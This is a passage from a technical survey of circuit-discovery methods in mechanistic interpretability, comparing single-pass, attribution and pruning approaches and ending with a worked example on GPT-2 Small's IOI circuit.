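They then repeated the survey on computer code, arithmetic and text in several languages. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on ordinary text. Addition and subtraction mostly used the same heads, but several heads were active for only one of them. Some heads specialised in non-English text, but none in a single language.

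The model's weights support part of this. Ferrando and Voita calculated which tokens the code heads' output directions promote and found groups such as "iOS", "Xcode" and "iPhone". The calculation did not use the code samples, so its result makes the survey more convincing. But they did not ablate these heads, so we don't know whether Llama 2 would write worse code without them.

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used the same method to follow how a model learns facts. They extracted routes for 160 facts in 41 versions of OLMo-7B saved during training. They chose flow routes largely because interventional methods would have needed too much compute and memory. The number of heads that regularly appeared in the routes rose from 113 to 423, or from 11 to 41 percent of all heads. Most of the early heads contributed to every kind of token, and more specialised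 heads appeared later.

The heads that contributed only to particular answers changed the most, with a Jaccard overlap of just 0.2 between the last two versions. Those versions are about 450,000 training steps apart, more than two thirds of the whole run, so the low overlap is weaker evidence of rapid change than it seems.

Hakimi and colleagues also argue that flow routes avoid the problem of self-repair. The method removes nothing, so it triggers no repair, but for the same reason it can't reveal a dormant backup.

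Single-pass methods are also good enough for forming hypotheses and choosing which heads to examine, since a bad guess wastes only the time spent testing it. If a counterfactual is available, however, EAP usually gives a better shortlist and needs only two more passes per prompt.

### When it is not enough

A single-pass result can't support a claim that something is absent. An edge may be missing from the extracted graph because its score fell just below the threshold, because it affects only where a later head attends, or because it belongs to a dormant backup head.

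Comparisons of mechanisms also need interventions, because different edges need not mean different mechanisms.

Editing a model often requires a complete circuit. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, a 2026 paper, describes alternative computation paths for facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Editing one path could therefore leave the old fact available through another. A safety argument that a model can't do something once a circuit is disabled has the same weakness.

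That paper also found that the location of the computation depended on the ablation. When the researchers stopped feeding counterfactual noise into the layers outside the path, their search placed the computation in much later layers. Anyone planning an edit should therefore test it under the conditions in which the edited model will run.

Tasks that rely heavily on MLPs need a method that measures what the MLPs do. For example, an attention graph of the greater-than task would not show how the MLPs favour later years. Scoring individual MLP neurons with RelP, or patching the MLPs, would be better.

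### Cheap first, full second

Several groups have used a fast method to narrow the search before running a slower one. They use different baselines, so the last column of the table gives the baseline for each result.

| Combination | Tested on | Time saved | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune heads, then path patching | 5 tasks, 4 models | 60–93% | Logit difference recovered: 76.0% with path patching alone, 70.4% combined |
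| EAP, then Edge Pruning | IOI, GPT-2 Small | 46% | Logit difference: 3.48 with Edge Pruning alone, 3.42 combined |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG scores | 3 combinations of task and model | Not reported | Compared with EAP-IG alone: CPR rises from 1.59 to 1.75, CMD worsens from 0.03 to 0.04 |

*APP* introduces Accelerated Path Patching, which first computes two pruning scores for each attention head. One combines the size of the head's weights with its activations on the original prompts. The other uses the difference between its activations on the original and counterfactual prompts. The difference score alone can miss previous-token heads, which attend the same way on both prompts but can still be essential. The method therefore keeps every head that either score selects, prunes the others (56 percent of heads on average), and runs path patching on the remaining heads.

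For IOI in GPT-2 Small, path patching alone found 21 heads that recovered 97 percent of the logit difference. The pruning stage kept 54 heads, including 19 of those 21. From those 54, path patching selected 18 of the original 21 and one other head, which together recovered only 82 percent. With looser settings, the combined method found 31 heads that recovered 92 percent. So part of the loss came from the final selection rather than the pruning.

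In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) used EAP to remove some edges before running Edge Pruning. The combination took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone and 4 for EAP alone. When EAP alone had to remove about 94 percent of the edges, it lost some of the S-Inhibition Heads, whose individual scores are low. The combination kept all four of these heads because its EAP stage used a lenient threshold. Gu and colleagues had not optimised that threshold and tested only one task in one model, so it's unclear how lenient it would have to be elsewhere.

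The 2025 shared-task entry by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues converts EAP-IG scores into starting values for the masks, then trains those masks with Edge Pruning for 1,000 steps. An edge with a low score starts at a disadvantage, but training can still bring it back because the first stage doesn't delete any edges.

We can't tell from the entry's results how much this warm start helps, because the comparison is with EAP-IG rather than with Edge Pruning from an ordinary start. Mondorf and colleagues also chose their settings to maximize CPR minus CMD. CPR varies over a much wider range, which may explain why only CPR improved. They also tried adding information flow routes to their combination of methods, but left them out because the results were clearly weaker.

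### Checking what the first stage discarded

The second stage can't recover an edge or head that the first stage deleted. For IOI in GPT-2 Large, ordinary path patching selected 193 heads, but Accelerated Path Patching's pruning stage discarded 90 of them. Its final circuit recovered 68 percent of the logit difference, compared with 93 percent for the circuit from ordinary path patching.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied this problem for attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching whole components in the same way that EAP does for edges. They recommend patching the components one by one, starting with the highest estimates. This removes components that scored well by mistake, but not the opposite error, an important component with a low score. They found two common causes of that error and a partial remedy for each:

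1. A head that gives almost all its attention to one token is saturated, so the gradient misses the effect of replacing its whole query. Recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for later layers avoids this. It takes less compute than two extra forward passes.
2. A component's direct effect may nearly cancel its effect through later layers. Suppose the two are 10 and −9, for a true total of 1. If the gradient method estimates the −9 as −9.9, the total falls to 0.1. Repeating the backward pass with a different layer blocked each time, then averaging the absolute estimates, makes such cancellation less likely to hide the component.

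Kramár and colleagues also suggest patching random subsets of the discarded components, to bound how large an effect the first stage could have missed. Suppose each subset contains half of them. A given component has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in none of ten subsets. Two given components that can substitute for each other have about a 94 percent chance of appearing together in at least one, so the check can also find components that look unimportant when patched alone. It can still miss an effect that other components in the subset cancel. It can also miss a backup for part of the circuit, so it is worth repeating with important parts of the circuit ablated.

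Another approach is to find out which scores are doubtful. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, define a reliability score

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|δᵀ∇M|)

where δ is the change that patching makes to an activation, M is the output measure, and ∇M and H are its first and second derivatives. R compares the largest term that a straight-line estimate usually leaves out with the estimate itself. If R is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

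Suppose the output is e² and patching lowers e from 3 to 1. The true change is −8, and the straight-line estimate is 6 × (−2) = −12. The omitted term is +4, so R is 4/12, or about 0.33. Adding the term to the estimate gives exactly −8, but in a real network the correction is only approximate. A version that divides the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

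Zhang and Wang recommend scoring everything with attribution patching, flagging components with a high R, and correcting only those. But the simple correction uses the same quantity as R, so once R is known, there is little reason not to correct the other components too. Flagging is more useful for deciding which components warrant the extra compute of the five-step version or real patching.

Cross-checking with a different kind of method can help too. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit with both gradient-based and search-based methods. Agreement between EAP and ACDC would be better evidence than agreement between EAP and EAP-IG, because EAP and EAP-IG both rely on gradients and can share the same errors.

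### A worked decision on IOI

Suppose a researcher wants to study how GPT-2 Small chooses "Mary" in the sentence about the store. The researcher writes 200 sentences from one template, using 100 to extract the circuit and 100 to test it. In the steps below, numbers marked "illustrative" are invented, and the others come from the studies described earlier.

1. **Extract.** The backward walk of Manvi and Tajreen needs one pass per sentence and keeps about 195 edges.
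2. **Control.** The researcher builds 100 control sets matched for the attention they remove. Suppose the most damaging one lowers the logit difference by 2.4 (illustrative), less than half the drop of 5.30 that Manvi and Tajreen measured for the extracted edges. The extracted edges pass.
3. **Decide whether to escalate.** If the aim was to choose heads for closer study, the researcher can stop here. To claim that a set of edges suffices, a better method is necessary. Sentences with three different names provide a natural counterfactual, and EAP-IG needs no more passes than the walk with ten random controls, so compute is not a good reason to stay with the walk.
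4. **Test sufficiency.** EAP-IG's circuits for IOI levelled off well short of full faithfulness, so the researcher will probably need Edge Pruning as well. Filtering the edges with EAP first would save about 22 minutes, which is hardly worth the risk on a model this small. Suppose the logit difference on the test sentences is 3.5 for the model, 3.3 for the new circuit and 0 with everything ablated (all illustrative). The circuit's faithfulness is then 3.3 / 3.5, or 0.94.
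5. **Look for backups.** The researcher removes the three Name Movers from both the model and the circuit. The model loses only about 5 percent of its logit difference, which leaves about 3.3. Suppose the circuit falls to 1.2 (illustrative). The gap of 2.1 means that the circuit lacks much of what the model can use instead. The researcher can search for the missing heads and test again, or describe the circuit as incomplete.

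A researcher who stops there could reasonably claim that "on new sentences from this template, these edges reproduce 94 percent of GPT-2 Small's logit difference when everything else takes its value from sentences with three different names. The circuit omits some of the backups for the Name Movers." Calling these edges "the IOI circuit" would claim more than the tests support.

Explaining how the model finds the name would also require testing individual connections. Variengien, a co-author of the original IOI study, points out that its faithfulness test kept whole heads. The Name Movers could therefore still receive the Induction Heads' normal output at the second "John". A high score does not confirm that the information took the proposed route through the S-Inhibition Heads. Path patching can test that route directly.

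The claim should also specify the prompt template. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that GPT-2 Small reused every component of the IOI circuit, with additional input edges, on prompts designed to challenge the circuit's supposed algorithm. A list of heads may therefore apply to more prompts than a list of edges, and the researcher would have to retest the edges before extending the claim to other wordings.
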